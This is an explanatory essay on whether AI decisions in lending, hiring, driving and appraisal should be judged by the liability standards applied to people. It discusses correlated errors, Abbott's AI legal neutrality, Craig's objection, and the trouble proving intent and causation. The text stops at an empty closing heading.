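# Where holding AI to the legal standards applied to humans breaks down

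## What legal standards written for people take for granted

Companies use artificial intelligence to decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview, which shares to buy and which posts to take down. Most of the law on these decisions dates from when people made them. Judges and legislatures worked out when people must pay for harm they cause others, how much care they owe each other, and which reasons for rejecting an applicant are illegal. Many lawyers hold that a machine doing a person's job should meet the same legal standard as the person, a principle that the law professor Ryan Abbott calls AI legal neutrality.

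Suppose a bank employs 2,000 loan officers, who each decide 500 applications a year and wrongly refuse five of them, or 1%. Together they wrongly refuse about 10,000 of a million applications. The bank then replaces them all with a model, a program that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay. The model also wrongly refuses 1%. A court could simply hold the model to the officers' standard if the error rate were all that mattered.

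But the officers made mistakes for many separate reasons. One misread a payslip, another was tired, another took a dislike to the applicant. The model may make most of its mistakes for a single reason. If it marks down anyone whose wages come from two employers, everyone in that position gets the same refusal at every branch, and no officer made the decision. The standards below work well for the officers, but whether they work for the model depends on facts that an error rate does not capture.

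### The standards

Several of these standards come from tort law, the rules on harm one party does to another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a guide for members of the US Congress, gives tort law three purposes: compensating people for wrongful injury, deterring others from causing it, and punishing those who do. The standards differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove.

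Some wrongs require intent. A man commits battery if he punches a bystander on purpose, but not if he trips and falls into her. Fraud and market manipulation require a kind of guilty knowledge or intent that lawyers call scienter. A trader has scienter if he places orders he plans to cancel in order to fool other traders about demand, but not if he places the same orders intending to trade and then changes his mind.

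Recklessness is less blameworthy than intent. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A driver who races a friend past a school as classes let out does not want to hit a child, but he knows he might.

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The standard example is a motorist who looks at his phone and causes a crash. The victim must show that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her injury, which normally must be of a kind he could have anticipated. One well-known test of reasonable care, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If a check would remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss, the expected harm is $200, so skipping the check is negligent if it costs $50 but not if it costs $500. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability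 in Modern Markets*, stresses that a negligence rule therefore leaves room for some harm, because people can take reasonable risks and the victim bears the loss when one goes badly.

Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. If a soda bottle explodes in a customer's hand because of a manufacturing defect, the seller pays. Courts justify this partly by arguing that a business can usually bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the customer can.

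Vicarious liability makes one party answer for the wrongs of another who acts for it. Crenshaw's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?* gives the example of a customer who seeks to hold a garden centre liable for harm that its employee caused. She must prove that the employee was negligent and was going about the garden centre's business at the time, but she doesn't have to prove that the garden centre itself did anything wrong.

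Discrimination law has two further standards. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a manager throws away every application from a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they measured anything the jobs required.

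*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. First, the worker shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The employer may then answer that the practice relates to the job and meets a business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective and less discriminatory practice that the employer refused to use. Selbst regards the business-necessity defence as a safety valve that keeps employers from being strictly liable for inequalities that arose long before anyone applied for the job. The defence makes the case depend on whether the employer made a choice it should not have made. On his reading, disparate-impact law therefore still requires fault, even though it does not require intent.

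The US government wants to narrow disparate-impact liability further. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop it as far as they could, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal hiring guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. Its opinion confines the standard to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). That would bring disparate impact much closer to disparate treatment. Neither the order nor the opinion repeals the Civil Rights Act, though. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which issued the guidelines, argues that the act's disparate-impact provisions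 still protect workers, including from AI screening tools (2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*).

### Four assumptions about the decision-maker

Legal standards written for people assume a decision-maker who handles few cases and whose mistakes are largely independent of other people's. They also assume that there is time to notice a mistake and stop, and that when something goes wrong, the victim can identify the decision-maker and a court or an employer can sanction her. Statutes rarely state these assumptions, but the standards depend on each of them.

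Legal standards written for people assume that one person can do only so much damage before somebody intervenes. This is a large part of why negligence law can forgive reasonable mistakes and why damages work as a remedy. If a careless driver does $3,000 of damage, he or his insurer pays $3,000 and the matter ends. Damages stop working as a remedy once a single mistake can cost more than the defendant owns. A firm worth $100 million loses everything whether it causes $100 million of harm or $10 billion, so liability beyond $100 million gives it no further reason to be careful. Yadav argues that automated trading has reached this point, with firms able to create far larger risks than they could ever pay for.

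The law often relies on people making errors independently of one another. A lender who refuses a good applicant for a foolish but lawful reason generally owes her nothing. That is tolerable because another lender will probably not refuse her for the same reason. An appeal is useful only if the second judge does not share the first judge's mistake. Insurers can cover thousands of doctors because the doctors do not all misdiagnose patients at the same time.

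Legal standards written for people assume there is time to notice harm. Liability comes after the harm, but it can still control behaviour if harm accumulates slowly enough for the first complaints to reach a manager before most of the damage is done. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital meant to send 212 customer orders to the New York Stock Exchange. A faulty program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, then took over fourteen months to establish that Knight had broken its rules. Knight's own loss was a harsher punishment than any fine, but it also came after the event. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on why accountability for AI fails, calls this mismatch "synchronic overload", which occurs when the speed, scale and complexity of a system exceed what its human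 overseers can handle at that moment.

Deterrence depends on a person who has something to lose. In the economic theory that Yadav summarises, traders weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against what they would lose if punished. Suppose a loan officer can earn a $2,000 bonus by approving a loan she knows is bad, but runs a 10% risk of losing a job worth $60,000 to her. The expected cost is $6,000, three times the bonus, so she has good reason to turn the loan down. A model has no job to lose, so this calculation doesn't apply to it.

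Someone else must therefore face the sanction. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in its draft statement on AI liability under English law, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The bank does have legal personality. If a court fines the bank, the bank has a reason to fix the model, so deterrence shifts to the firm when there is no officer to punish.

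To make the garden centre vicariously liable, Crenshaw's customer had to prove that an employee was negligent. A program is not an employee, so a refused applicant who wants to use negligence law must look for carelessness by the bank itself, in how it bought, tested or supervised the model. She may struggle to find someone to blame there too. In *No One to Blame*, an AI engineer says that "it is difficult to point the finger at someone".

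Selbst observes that no theory of negligence makes a person liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. He imagines a hospital where doctors misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 cancer screenings and an AI tool reduces that to 50. Machines make different errors from doctors, so the 50 patients are likely to be almost entirely different people from the original 100. Each can fairly complain that a doctor working alone would probably have got her case right. But although patients as a group are safer, those who are hurt have lost their claim, because they can't easily show that anyone was careless. The hospital did well to adopt the tool, and the doctor often had no way of knowing that this particular output was wrong.

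### The arithmetic of shared errors

Of the four assumptions, independence is the easiest to underrate, because breaking it leaves the average unchanged. Some simple probability makes the point.

Let *n* be the number of decisions and *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong. Let *r* be the correlation between any two errors. If *r* is 0, one mistake gives no information about another. If *r* is 1, the decisions are either all right or all wrong. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one, is

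*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The formula for the variance has two parts. Each of the *n* decisions contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions contributes *r* times *p*(1 − *p*). A million decisions form nearly a trillion such pairs, so even a tiny correlation makes the second part much larger than the first.

Here is the result for a million loan decisions at an error rate of 1%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far an outcome typically falls from the average.

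| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 |

With a correlation of 0.01, one wrong decision raises the chance that another is wrong only from 1% to just under 2%, but the standard deviation of the yearly number of wrong refusals becomes a hundred times larger. If errors are independent, the bank can expect very close to 10,000 wrong refusals every year. With a correlation of 0.01, it might see a few hundred one year and 30,000 another, and neither would be a freak result. An auditor who checked the model in the year with few errors would have learned little about how many to expect in the other.

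Each officer surely had blind spots too, which would have made her own errors correlated. Suppose that any two errors by the same officer have that same correlation of 0.01, while errors by different officers are independent. The standard deviation of the total number of errors across all 2,000 officers is then about 244. If one model replaces them and the same correlation holds across all million decisions, the standard deviation is about 9,950, some forty times as large. This is true even if the model is no more prone to blind spots than an officer, because the blind spots of separate officers mostly cancelled out and those of a single model do not.

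In the second example, a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they all make the same decision about her, so the chance rises to one in five. This is an extreme case of what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

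On average she gets two wrong rejections, whether the ten employers share a model or decide independently. An inspector who visited any one of them would find a 20% error rate in both cases, and would have no reason to treat that employer differently. But sharing a model takes systemic rejection, which means being turned down everywhere one applies, from practically impossible to common without making any employer's record worse. If five of the ten share the model and the other five decide independently, the chance falls in between, at about one in 16,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on how closely employers' errors match, and this arithmetic can't establish how closely they match in practice. That requires evidence from real employers.

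### People were never fully independent either

An obvious objection is that the 2,000 loan officers were never fully independent, because they worked for one bank and followed one manual. Companies exist partly to make many people decide alike. If the manual told the officers to refuse anyone with less than two years in a job, they all refused the same people for the same bad reason, and no individual officer was to blame. Long before anyone worried about AI, lenders who bought the same credit scores also shared whatever mistakes those scores contained.

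People who decide separately can still make the same mistakes, because they share habits of mind. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges tend to give too much weight to the most striking features of a case, and that they do especially badly compared with an algorithm when defendants are high-risk. Because these mistakes are systematic, adding more judges will not average them out. One study in the review found that an algorithm did better than judges alone if it replaced them only where their mistakes were systematic. But another study found that a risk score for bail decisions misclassified more defendants than human judges did, and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

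The law also dealt with shared error before AI, and in places it changed to do so. Duke Power applied one diploma rule to everyone, and the Supreme Court responded with a standard under which courts examine the practice rather than a manager's intent. Strict liability for defective products suits mass production, where one factory fault can affect thousands of bottles.

So people and machines differ in degree, and the variance formula gives a rough idea of how much. Correlation contributes more to the variance than chance does once (*n* − 1)*r* exceeds 1, or, when *n* is large, once *r* exceeds about 1/*n*. That threshold is about one in 500 for the officer with 500 cases and one in a million for the model with a million cases. A correlation of one in ten thousand would add 5% to the variance of the officer's errors, which nobody would notice, but it would multiply the variance of the model's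 errors by about a hundred.

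## The case for one standard for people and machines

A bank choosing between loan officers and a model will compare their wages, licence fees, error rates and potential legal liability. Ryan Abbott doesn't want the law to favour either option. His principle of AI legal neutrality, set out in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), is that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior".

Abbott argues that the law currently pushes some businesses toward AI and others away from it. A manufacturer may replace workers with machines that do the job less well because it saves tax. A research company may avoid AI that invents better than its staff because it might not own the results. Neutrality between people and machines is meant to benefit people, who he thinks are better off when businesses give each task to whoever or whatever does it best. AI itself has no moral claim to rights, he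 writes, because it lacks humanlike consciousness and interests.

### The driving example

Abbott develops the argument most fully for accidents. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) starts from a difference in how US courts treat the same injury. If a taxi driver runs over a pedestrian, the pedestrian must prove that the driver was negligent. If self-driving software runs her over, she can sue under product liability, which makes manufacturers and retailers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. She must prove a defect, but not that anyone was careless.

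If the two drivers cost a taxi company the same apart from liability, the company should prefer the human, because the software is subject to strict liability, which is easier to establish than a human driver's negligence. The software's manufacturer would usually pay the pedestrian, but Abbott expects it to pass on some of the cost through a higher price.

That matters if the software is safer. Abbott imagines two cars that each travel 10 billion miles, one driven by a person and the other by a computer. The person kills someone every 100 million miles, which was close to the US average when Abbott wrote, and the computer kills someone every billion miles.

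| Who drives the two cars | Deaths |
|---|---|
| One human, one computer | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| One human, one computer made ten times safer still | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Two of the original computers | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Strict liability gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to improve the computer, but improving it saves nine lives, while replacing the human driver saves ninety. Abbott concludes that once computers are safer than people, the law should accept a weaker incentive to improve them in return for getting more of them onto the road.

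The conclusion depends on how many people would switch because of the change in liability, which the example leaves out. On these figures, negligence saves more lives only if it moves more than a tenth of human driving to computers. If it moves less than that, and strict liability would have produced the tenfold improvement, strict liability saves more lives.

Abbott would treat only some machines this way, and he uses three crane accidents to show which. In the first, the operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby. In the second, the crane tips over although the operator is using it properly. In the third, a computer running an unmanned crane mistakes the drop-off point and drops the frame. Current law groups the computer's mistake with the tipping crane, since both involve a defective product. Abbott thinks it belongs with the operator's mistake, because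 the computer was doing the operator's job and failed in the same way. He would keep strict liability for the crane that tips over.

To avoid strict liability, the supplier would also have to prove that its computer is more likely than not safer, on average, than a person. If Tesla predicted one death every 200 million miles and an injured plaintiff showed that the real figure was one every 50 million, strict liability would apply again. Abbott considers letting a manufacturer rely on its honest belief that the product was safe, but rejects the idea because it would weaken the incentive to keep checking.

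Courts would then judge what the computer did, without asking how carefully the company had designed it. This would help the patients in the earlier hospital example, whose cancers the AI tool missed and a doctor would probably have caught. Under Abbott's test they wouldn't need to show that anyone was careless, because the computer is probably liable for missing a tumour that a physician should have detected. Since a computer owns nothing, the supplier would pay.

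Abbott also considers software that is better than people at avoiding collisions in general but worse at avoiding white cars. A single model tends to produce this kind of shared error. Abbott would still apply negligence to a crash with a white car, as long as total collisions fall and the crashes with white cars aren't disproportionately harmful. The owner of the white car could probably win, because a reasonable driver would have seen it. Abbott's proposal can therefore compensate people hurt by a patterned error, but he accepts the pattern itself when the average improves.

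### When the computer sets the standard

The second half of Abbott's proposal is that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done.

Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. A human driver may escape liability today if no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. But if the same make of car can stop in about 100 feet under automated control, the human driver is liable under the "reasonable computer" standard for hitting the child, even though he did his best.

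Abbott answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that negligence law already works this way for people of below-average ability. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard for a man who lacked normal intelligence. Today, a driver with slow reflexes usually can't use them as a defense. A reasonable-computer standard would put nearly all drivers in the same position. They could still drive, but they would pay for the accidents they caused, and their insurance would cost more. The standard wouldn't apply to someone who had no access to such a computer, couldn't reasonably afford one, or had an overriding reason not to use one, such as a regulation requiring a human operator.

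A less radical rule would keep the reasonable-person standard but ask whether a reasonable person would have been driving at all. Abbott rejects this because it can punish people for doing something they do better than the machine. For example, software might be ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe on ice. Suppose a careful driver skids on black ice and hits someone. The software's overall safety record would count against her if the court asked whether she should have handed over control, but she would probably not be liable if it asked whether the computer would have avoided this accident.

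Eventually courts would compare computers with each other, for instance by asking how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped in a case where a self-driving Audi failed to stop. "One standard" would then mean that whoever does the job must do it about as safely as the best practical alternative, rather than to the standard people used to meet.

### No harsher rule, and no excuse

AI legal neutrality holds that AI should face no harsher rule than a person doing the same job, and that using AI should excuse nobody. Someone can accept either claim without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A lawyer who wants strict liability for all AI rejects the first but can still insist that AI is no excuse. A legislature could do the reverse by placing no special burden on AI while exempting companies from liability for what their software does unprompted.

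After Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a legal entity of its own and had to answer for what it told people. The Canadian tribunal that decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* disagreed and made the airline honour the promise (Lior, 2024, *Holding AI Accountable*).

The heads of four US agencies had already ruled out such excuses in April 2023. The agencies were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". It cited a CFPB circular under which a lender that breaks credit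 law can't excuse itself by saying its technology was too complex, opaque or new. In the CFPB's press release, Lina Khan, then FTC chair, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Nine agencies repeated the pledge in April 2024, Bloomberg Law reported.

Agencies have since removed or withdrawn much of the guidance related to the statement. In early 2025 the employment commission took down its 2023 guidance on AI, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). That May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents while it reviewed them. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The documents include the circular on complex algorithms, according to the list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. By March 2026,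 the employment commission's AI page, which had carried the joint statements, no longer existed, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Removing the 2023 statement did not repeal the statutes whose requirements it described. A closing note in the statement said that it created no rights and that nobody could enforce it. But its removal leaves employers and lenders with less warning of how an agency will read the law, and it suggests that the agencies are less eager to bring cases.

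Connecticut has put the no-excuse rule into a statute. Under Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an employer's use of automated decision technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. The provision covers technology whose output is a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act, Senate Bill 5, on May 27, 2026, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). The provision took effect on October 1, 2026, but employers do not have to tell applicants about the technology until October 2027.

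The Connecticut act also lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. Courts could hardly ask about such testing for a human manager, because no employer can test a manager on 10,000 sample applications before letting her hire anyone. So although the act is built on the idea that AI changes nothing, it allows for some difference between people and software.

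California's rule is broader. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

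A no-excuse rule takes away a defence, but it doesn't supply a missing part of the claim. If a hiring model rejects a Connecticut woman because she has held two part-time jobs at once, she must still connect that reason to her sex or another protected trait. If she can't, the employer needs no excuse. A Californian who sues a bank for negligence must likewise show that the bank was careless. Forbidding people to blame the machine doesn't help when nobody was careless or nobody had the guilty state of mind the law requires.

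### Whether existing tort law can adapt

Some scholars think courts can fill those gaps with doctrines they already have. Lior points out that lawyers predicted the collapse of tort law after the Industrial Revolution, and again with the hot air balloon, the car, the aeroplane and the internet. She argues that courts adjusted the rules each time without replacing them. They tended to start with strict liability because they knew little about the new risks, then move to negligence as the technology became safer and more familiar. Abbott's sequence is similar, although he would require each supplier to prove its case before the rule changes.

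Lior's most useful tool here is the employer's liability for an employee. A program isn't an employee, but she would treat it as a subordinate. The garden centre in the previous section was liable only for what its worker did in the course of the job. That limit excludes what lawyers call a frolic, when an employee abandons her work to run a private errand. An AI system has no private errands, so whoever controls it would answer for everything it does. If several companies share control, the victim could recover from any of them. A court would still need a way to decide whether the program itself did wrong, and Abbott's test, which compares its act with a reasonable person's, would provide one.

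Lior would also revive market share liability. American courts developed it for women whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy. The harm appeared so many years later that the daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer paid in proportion to its share of the market. The doctrine could help someone harmed by one of several near-identical AI systems, but courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except that drug.

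She concedes that negligence itself fits AI badly for now, because the Learned Hand test is so hard to apply. People don't yet agree on what the precautions are, let alone how likely or severe the harm would be.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, published in the law and security outlet *Lawfare*, Herbosch (2025) makes a similar argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Herbosch argues that today's agents are much like ordinary products. The developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, so it should bear most of the liability. But a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should be held responsible for that decision.

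Herbosch borrows a rule from medical malpractice for cases where nobody can tell whether better care would have prevented the harm. Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance, multiplying the total harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. If a patient suffered $200,000 of harm and there is a 30% probability that negligence caused it, she gets $60,000. The rule deals only with doubt about causation, so the patient must still show that someone was at fault.

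Herbosch also questions Abbott's starting point. Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. But most harmful AI outputs come from training, and courts usually treat flaws in training as design defects. For these, courts commonly weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer, which is much like a negligence test. If Herbosch is right, developers of driving software may already face something close to the negligence rule Abbott wants for them, and the law distorts the choice between person and machine less than Abbott supposes. Herbosch, unlike Abbott, would hold developers strictly liable for bad training data by treating it as a manufacturing defect.

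In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) calls proposals to overturn conventional liability "ahistorical" and prefers to make fault easier to establish. His title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that doesn't normally happen without it.

The history is less reassuring than either Casey or Lior suggests. Workers' compensation, which Lior counts among tort law's adaptations to the Industrial Revolution, looks more like a replacement for tort law. Legislatures created it because negligence suits served injured workers badly. It pays injured employees whether or not anyone was at fault, and in return generally stops them from suing their employer.

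The car is a better precedent, but mostly for machines that cause similar accidents. A crash has a known time and place, and the victim knows she has been hit. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never learn that a model was involved, or that she was the better candidate. Abbott's test requires the supplier to show that its system makes fewer mistakes than people do. That is feasible for collisions, but much harder when nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

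### Craig's objection

Craig (2022), replying to Abbott's book in *The Relational Robot*, objects to comparing the behavior of one person with that of one machine, as neutrality requires. She thinks this comparison focuses too narrowly on the individual actor and relies on analogies that create a false equivalence. In her view, the law should pursue its purposes consistently, which may require treating different technologies differently. It should assign rights and duties by considering the relationships that those rights and duties create between people and machines.

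Craig develops the point mainly through patents and copyright. Copyright exists partly to encourage people to write. A novelist and a program may produce similar pages, but the program needs no encouragement, so similar output is a weak reason to give both the same protection.

The same objection applies to the bank. A neutral court would find that the loan officer and the model each wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, and would hold them to the same rule. But the bank replaced 2,000 officers with one model, so the useful comparison is between the model and all the officers together. Comparing their decisions one pair at a time misses anything that depends on how the decisions relate to each other.

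The best reply is that Abbott, in the pages that Heller reproduces, calls neutrality an "appropriate default that may be departed from when there are good reasons". He accepts that AI isn't like a person even when it behaves like one, and that neutrality shouldn't come at the expense of transparency and accountability. His driving proposal isn't strictly neutral either, because a software supplier has to prove better-than-average safety before courts judge it in negligence, while a newly licensed driver doesn't. The proposal consistently aims to reduce accidents, so he and Craig are closer on that subject than their slogans suggest.

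Craig could answer that a default still decides who wins when evidence is missing, as it often is. A refused applicant can't inspect the model or see who else it refused. If she must show why the ordinary rule shouldn't apply, the bank can win without offering any evidence. Neutrality is therefore much easier to defend if the burden falls on the company that has the data, which is where Abbott puts it for driving.

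### What would displace the default

If a model makes more mistakes than people, it fails the common standard, but that does not justify a different one. Justifying a different standard requires evidence that people and the model make mistakes equally often, but that their mistakes still differ in total harm, in how easy they are to detect, or in how well liability deters them.

Even at the same error rate, total harm can differ if mistakes do more damage together than apart. In the driving example they don't, since twenty deaths are equally bad whether they have one cause or twenty. Hiring may be different. In the earlier example, a woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. Suppose each wrong rejection costs her $1,000 in delay, and being rejected by all ten costs her another $50,000 because she leaves her profession. If the employers decide independently,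 her expected loss is $2,000 plus about half a cent. If all ten share a model, it is $12,000. A court would need to know how often employers' rejections coincide and how much being shut out harms people.

Detection matters because a company expects to pay only for the mistakes that are discovered. Suppose investigators uncover one in ten of the officers' illegal refusals but only one in a hundred of the model's, and each discovery costs the bank $30,000. An illegal refusal then costs the bank $3,000 on average if an officer makes it and $300 if the model does. But the model's illegal refusals could also be easier to detect. An investigator can resubmit an application to the model with one detail changed, which she can't do with an officer who remembers the first version. A model that keeps good records might therefore be easier to police than the people it replaced, in which case detection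 would give the law no reason to be stricter with it.

Deterrence depends on whether the company that pays damages can correct the mistake and does so. A bank that built its own model can retrain it after one lost case and correct every branch at once, which it could not do by disciplining a single officer. But an employer that rents a model from a vendor may have no access to its workings. If the employer pays the damages and the vendor changes nothing, the model will keep rejecting the same people at every other firm that uses it.

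## The case for a standard that does not look for a guilty mind

Abbott's principle is easiest to apply when liability depends only on what the decision-maker did. A court can ask whether a computer braked in time, much as it would ask whether a driver did. But fraud, market manipulation and intentional discrimination also require proof of what somebody knew, believed or wanted. When a program makes the decision, nobody may have wanted the outcome the law forbids, or even known about it. Some lawyers conclude that in such cases courts should judge the people behind the program by a standard that does not require a guilty mind.

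Suppose a vendor sells a model that estimates what houses are worth, and a firm of appraisers uses it to value homes for buyers. In one county, the vendor's data list finished basements as rooms above ground, so the model overvalues houses with finished basements there by about $40,000. Over a year, 3,000 buyers rely on these valuations and overpay by a total of $120 million. One of them pays $340,000 for a house worth $300,000. Nobody at the vendor or the firm knows about the error.

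### Looking for intent

The buyer could accuse the firm of fraud, but she would have to show that it did not believe its own valuation. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes a very similar hypothetical case, in which a bank uses AI to appraise the homes behind its mortgage securities and gives the results to investors. American courts treat a valuation as an opinion, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The bank can answer that it tested the model carefully and believed the results, which will usually be true.

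A human appraiser who wrote down $340,000 while believing the house was worth $300,000 would be lying, and an email to a colleague might prove it. The model has no separate estimate that such evidence could reveal.

*Omnicare* also allows investors to sue over an opinion that leaves out important facts about its basis. Bathaee expects these claims to fail too. If the investors allege that the model ignored the size of the houses, the bank can show that it supplied the model with their square footage. The investors then have to prove how much weight the model gave that figure, and they may have no way to find out.

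Other intent requirements keep claims out of court. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law with a racially unequal effect is unconstitutional only if there is evidence of discriminatory intent. Bathaee gives the example of a judge who follows the sentencing recommendations of an AI system that learned from biased sentences and relies heavily on zip codes. The same problem could arise if the county used the appraisal model to set property taxes and most of the overvalued basements were in Black neighbourhoods. The homeowners could show that their bills were too high, but not that any official wanted them to be, so a court might dismiss their constitutional claim before an expert had looked at the model.

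Opening the model would not solve the problem, though Bathaee blames much of it on opacity. If the vendor published everything, the buyer would know exactly why she overpaid but still could not name anyone who lied. Transparency helps prove intent only if somebody had a bad intention and left traces of it in the design.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an autonomous agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which such agents stick to goals and form their own strategies. Their factors could matter for an agent that plans a deception to reach its target, but they wouldn't help the house buyer, because a model that only turns a floor plan into a price has no strategy to examine.

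### Tracing the loss to the error

Causation can also be hard to prove, because the harm normally has to be foreseeable. Bathaee argues that if even the creator of a model can't predict what it will do, a reasonable person can't either.

Selbst thinks this overstates the difficulty. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a move that no expert expected, but it was still playing Go. In the same way, a faulty diagnostic tool produces misdiagnoses and a faulty valuation model produces bad valuations. The kind of harm is predictable even if nobody can say in advance which houses the model will misvalue.

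Fraud law also requires the victim to have relied on the lie, which can hurt victims who use AI. Bathaee imagines an investor whose AI buys shares in a company that lied about its research. The investor has to show that the lie affected the AI's choice. A court could instead require the company to show that the lie had no effect, but then the company would have to explain a model it has never seen.

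How serious this is depends on what an expert can do with the model afterwards. Bathaee describes two idealised types of black box. A model is a weak black box if experts can probe it to roughly rank the factors by importance, and a strong one if nobody can analyse it even after the event. In the basement case, an expert with a working copy of the model could value the house twice, changing only the basement entry, and compare the prices. If a system's answers vary from run to run, the expert would need many trials.

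But the expert needs the model as it was on the day of the valuation, which Bathaee calls a snapshot. If the vendor has retrained it since, the expert will be testing a different model. A duty to keep old versions would therefore solve much of the causation problem without changing the legal test, but it would not help with intent.

### What the appraiser could have done

The buyer could drop the fraud claim and sue the appraiser for negligence. Suppose the appraiser would have valued the house at $305,000 without the model. When their valuations have differed by this much in the past, the model's has been right more often than hers. If she rejects its valuation whenever it surprises her, she'll make more mistakes.

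Selbst sees this as a general problem with tools that help people decide. Firms buy them to find patterns that people miss, so a surprising answer is not evidence of an error. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from such a tool has to accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith". The tool's output can also change the facts used to check it. The buyer pays $340,000 because of the valuation, and the sale then goes into the records as evidence that the valuation was right.

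A court could ask whether the firm should have adopted the model at all. But if the model makes fewer errors than the appraisers, adopting it was reasonable, as it was for the hospital with the cancer-screening tool. Selbst argues that courts must then choose between strict liability and no liability for errors that no person could have detected.

Better explanations would allow some claims to succeed. Selbst describes a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthmatics noticed their symptoms early and got urgent treatment. Researchers spotted the problem because they could see the link and knew it made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known what to think.

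Whether the appraiser can catch the basement error depends on what the software shows her. If it shows 2,400 square feet above ground for a house that has 1,600, she is careless if she doesn't notice. If it shows only a price, she has little chance of catching the error.

Experience could also make negligence claims workable again. After enough complaints, appraisers might learn that the model misreads basements, and one who ignored the warning would be careless. Selbst doubts that this will happen reliably without new laws, because companies keep their models' failures secret and the technology changes quickly. The delay does more harm when errors are shared, because most of the 3,000 buyers may have moved in before the first complaint reaches a lawyer.

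The points above concern the people who use AI, but the buyer's best claim may be against the vendor that built the model, because it had the data and could have checked the basements.

### Judging the people behind the program

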